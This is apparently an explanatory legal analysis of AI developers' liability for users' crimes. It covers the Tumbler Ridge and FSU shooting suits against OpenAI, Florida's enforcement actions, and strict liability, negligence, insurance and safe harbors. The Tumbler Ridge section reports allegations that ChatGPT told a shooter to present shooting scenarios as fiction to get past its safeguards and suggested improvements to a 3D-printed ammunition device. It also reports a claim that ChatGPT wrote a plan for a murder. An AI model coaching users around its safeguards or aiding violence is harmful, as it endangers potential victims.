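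An AI developer that knows some of its users must be criminals, but not which ones, is in much the same position as Twitter was in Taamneh. Its defense is weaker if the model has written instructions for a particular attack, because that help is specific to the crime. The plaintiff would still have to show that the company gave the help knowingly, and usually no employee has read the conversation. Taamneh does not settle whether a warning from the company's monitoring software counts as knowledge.

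### Free speech and Section 230

A developer can argue that the First Amendment protects what its model writes. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who became gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, partly because the court would not treat the ideas in a book as a product. In 1997, another appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. An AI developer that trains its model to refuse requests for help with crimes would not concede that intent. The judge in Garcia declined to rule at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech.

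Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects a social network when a user posts a threat. Whether it covers chatbots is uncertain because the developer's model composes the answer, even though the user supplies the prompt. During Supreme Court arguments in a 2023 case, Justice Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not protect AI-generated text, but the Court did not decide the point.

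The two defenses are in tension, because the more a developer insists that the model's words are the developer's own protected speech, the harder it is to argue that somebody else provided them.

### The Tumbler Ridge suits

OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account about eight months before the attack without telling the police. Victims and their families have filed dozens of suits against OpenAI in federal court in California, where the company has its headquarters. They accuse it of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). They filed thirty of the suits in early September 2026, after mediation failed. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for walking away from the talks, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province also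 sued in October.

In motions filed in September, OpenAI argued that the cases should be heard in British Columbia because they concern the province's police, mental-health treatment and gun rules, and because the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). If the judge agrees, the American suits could end without a decision on what legal duties OpenAI had.

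OpenAI has also asked the court to reject the claims themselves. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company filed the motion some weeks before a largely unredacted copy became public on December 7. OpenAI argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn, and says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

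Those figures could help OpenAI by suggesting that the safeguards often worked, but they could also help the plaintiffs, since they suggest that one user gave the company 1,800 occasions to notice something wrong. They don't show how often ChatGPT should have refused and did not. The plaintiffs allege that updates in the fall of 2025 made violent content easier for her to get. OpenAI replies that she complained about the newer versions, said she would use another company's model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. If she did switch, the plaintiffs may find it harder to prove that ChatGPT's responses caused the attack.

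The magazine Mother Jones, relying partly on unnamed sources, has reported that ChatGPT advised her to present shooting scenarios as fiction to get around its safeguards. The magazine also reported that ChatGPT suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. No court has yet found that any of this happened or that it contributed to the deaths.

In the court's main ruling so far, on December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal most of the conversations quoted in the complaints. She allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing instructions for making weapons. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' messages, applies to ChatGPT. If courts eventually hold that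 the Act does not apply, developers will be freer to call the police and will have a weaker excuse for not doing so. The parties are still negotiating over the complete chat logs, and the court has not decided the question of duty.

### Florida State University and the attorney general

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and injured several others. Sutton's *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (2026) reports that a survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court in August 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. The wife of a man who died argues that the First Amendment does not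 protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

A North Carolina suit alleges more active help. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports the plaintiff's claim that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a "personalized plan" for murdering him. If the plaintiff can prove that, it would be harder for OpenAI to argue that the user's independent choice caused the harm, because its model would have shaped that choice.

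Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, began investigating OpenAI in April 2026 and expanded the inquiry into a criminal investigation two weeks later. On June 1 he filed a civil suit with ten consumer-protection counts, which seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Consumer-protection law mainly concerns whether a company misled its customers or treated them unfairly, so the state might win by showing that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's safety, without proving that ChatGPT caused the shooting. Such a win would do more to change the company's conduct than to compensate the wounded.

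In late September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). Eight more state attorneys general sued the company on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta over teenagers' use of social media.

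Uthmeier also wants a new law, announced on September 8, that would make a company liable if it owns, controls or distributes an AI product that "participates" in a crime (Reynolds, *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes*, 2026). The penalties would include large fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and suspension of the company's activity in Florida (WUWF, *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026). Legislators will not consider the proposal before March 2027 unless the governor or legislative leaders call a special session.

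Outside monitors could provide an independent account of what the developer missed and whom it wrongly blocked, which these cases lack. Suspension is much riskier for lawful users, because a developer facing a larger loss will cut off subscribers at a lower chance of harm. In the earlier two-threshold example, a $10 million penalty led the developer to cut off a subscriber at a one-in-42,000 chance of serious harm. If the penalty were the loss of $1 billion in Florida revenue, the developer would do so at about one in 4.2 million.

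### The case for making developers pay

Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law holds developers to too low a standard. If a driver runs somebody over, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a developer that runs all the standard tests is unlikely to be liable when a user gets around its safeguards and commits a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes to treat frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, so that the developer would pay for the harm even if it had been careful.

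Liability is attractive because it would make the developer, which knows most about its model, decide whether known precautions were good enough. If they weren't, it could delay the release. Weil expects developers to pass the cost on to customers, so a useful model would stay on the market at a higher price.

A broader version of this argument treats misuse as a design problem. Among millions of users, some will always be careless or malicious, and the manufacturer is often the only party that can change the product for all of them. Liability also leaves companies more freedom than a ban. A railroad whose sparks burn crops can keep running if it earns enough to pay the farmers. Workers' compensation similarly makes employers pay for most workplace injuries regardless of fault, which gives them a reason to put guards on their machines.

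Holding developers liable is harder to justify when users commit crimes than when they are careless. A saw guard works because the worker isn't trying to defeat it, while a fraudster will keep rewording a request until the model answers. Someone other than the developer may also be able to prevent the harm more cheaply. For example, a company can often stop a hacker by installing a free update.

Courts have so far been reluctant to expand the list of activities that carry strict liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts also usually decline to apply it to a dangerous object after the maker has sold it or otherwise lost control of it. That limit might protect the developer of an open-weight model but not the developer of a hosted one.

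Ramakrishnan favors negligence over strict liability, partly out of worry that strict liability would make developers too cautious and partly because negligence covers many kinds of carelessness, including poor protection of a model's weights. Ramakrishnan would still strengthen negligence law. For example, if a model did something that would be a crime or a serious civil wrong for a person, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless.

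### Strict liability and negligence compared

Suppose a developer's users will do an average of $3 million of harm a year. Monitoring would cost $1 million and prevent half of that harm, or $1.5 million, so it is worth buying.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm that occurs. Under negligence, it pays only for harm it could have prevented by taking a precaution that cost less than that harm.

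| Rule | Developer's cost without monitoring | Developer's cost with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $1 million |
| Negligence | $1.5 million | $1 million |
| Strict liability | $3 million | $2.5 million |

The developer monitors under either liability rule. The victims of the remaining $1.5 million of harm receive compensation under strict liability but not under negligence.

These results assume that courts can tell which crimes monitoring would have stopped. If courts know only that monitoring stops half of all crimes, each victim can prove a 50% chance that it would have helped, which is just short of "more likely than not." The developer then owes nothing for negligence and has no financial reason to monitor. Strict liability avoids this problem because the victim needs to prove only that the model caused the harm. But under either rule, if victims can trace less than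 two-thirds of the harm to the model, monitoring costs the developer more than it saves in damages.

Strict liability can also lead a developer to close a service worth keeping. If this one earns $2 million a year before these costs, it makes a $1 million profit under negligence and loses $500,000 under strict liability. Closing it would be right if the $2 million were its whole value, but if users gained another $5 million that the developer could not collect through higher prices, closing it would destroy $4.5 million of net value.

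Now suppose monitoring also wrongly cuts off lawful users, who lose $700,000. Monitoring then costs society $1.7 million and prevents only $1.5 million of harm, so a court that counted the users' loss would not find the developer negligent for not monitoring. Under strict liability, the developer would monitor anyway, because if it collected 12 cents of each dollar of value, as in the earlier example, it would lose only $84,000 from the mistaken bans. This is a good reason to prefer negligence, but only if someone tells the court about the lawful users, who are not parties to the case.

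Hindsight weakens the case for a negligence rule. Suppose a further check costs $1 million and would prevent only $200,000 of the remaining $1.5 million in harm. The check is a waste of money, but jurors who have just heard about a murder may think any responsible company would have bought it. If they would hold the developer liable for the full $1.5 million for skipping the check, the developer will buy it. Under strict liability, the jury doesn't have to judge the developer's care, and the developer would sensibly skip the check.

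### Catastrophes and insurance

Neither rule gives a developer enough incentive to prevent a harm larger than it can pay for. Suppose a model has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $10 million. A developer with $50 billion in assets can lose only those assets, so its expected loss is $500,000. It would not spend $1 million to halve the risk, even though that would save society an expected $5 million.

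Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer risked something far worse. These damages can account for a harm up to 1,000 times as large as insurance could cover if there are 1,000 such near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times as large if there are ten. Some catastrophes may give no warning, and courts would have to estimate the size of a disaster that did not happen. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore recommend regulating such risks directly, with lawsuits to supplement the regulation.

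Insurers could cover developers who are sued over users' crimes, much as they cover hotels that guests sue over poor security. Critics also object that nobody can insure against deliberate harm, but insurers generally refuse only damage that the policyholder causes on purpose. Here the user acts on purpose, and the developer is at most careless. The harder problem is pricing the policy, because a hotel's lapses usually affect one building at a time, while a single trick for getting around a model's safeguards can help thousands of criminals in the same week.

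Even with insurance, developers would have an incentive to close too many accounts. An insurer pays when a developer misses a crime but not when it wrongly closes an account, so it may demand stricter bans in return for a lower premium.

### Safe harbors for developers

A legislature could instead protect developers from liability if they take defined precautions. If the law listed the monitoring in the example, the developer would spend $1 million on it and owe nothing more. It would have no reason to buy the wasteful extra check, and it would have less reason to close the accounts of low-risk users because a missed crime would no longer lead to damages.

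Ohio has used this approach for data breaches since 2018. A business that follows a recognized security standard has a defense against claims that poor security led to a breach, and it must update its program within a year after the standard changes. The RISE Act, an AI bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some suits over mistakes by professionals, such as doctors, who use their models. Its main condition is that developers publish technical information, which would not by itself stop a criminal.

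A list of precautions can go out of date quickly. If criminals learned to evade the monitoring, so that it prevented a tenth of the harm instead of half, the developer would be spending $1 million to prevent $300,000 of harm, and the law would still protect it. The developer would have little reason to look for something better. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the extra $1.2 million of harm itself. The largest developers might also persuade the legislature to list whatever they already do, including measures a small competitor can't afford.

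Another danger, as the copyright safe harbor shows, is that the law itself would cause over-removal if the list told developers to close every account that received a certain number of flags. A better list would require an independent tester to measure how many dangerous requests a developer's safeguards missed and how many harmless ones they blocked, and would set a limit on each.

The law would also have to deal with a developer that knows about a specific threat. Full protection would let it ignore a user who had named a victim and a date, as long as its monitoring met the standard. But if it lost protection whenever it knew of a threat, it would have a reason not to look for threats. As a compromise, the law could presume that a developer on the list had taken reasonable care unless a plaintiff showed that its staff had ignored a specific warning or knew that a precaution had stopped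 working. The independent tests would then matter even more, because they would stop a developer from keeping its protection by avoiding bad news about its own safeguards.
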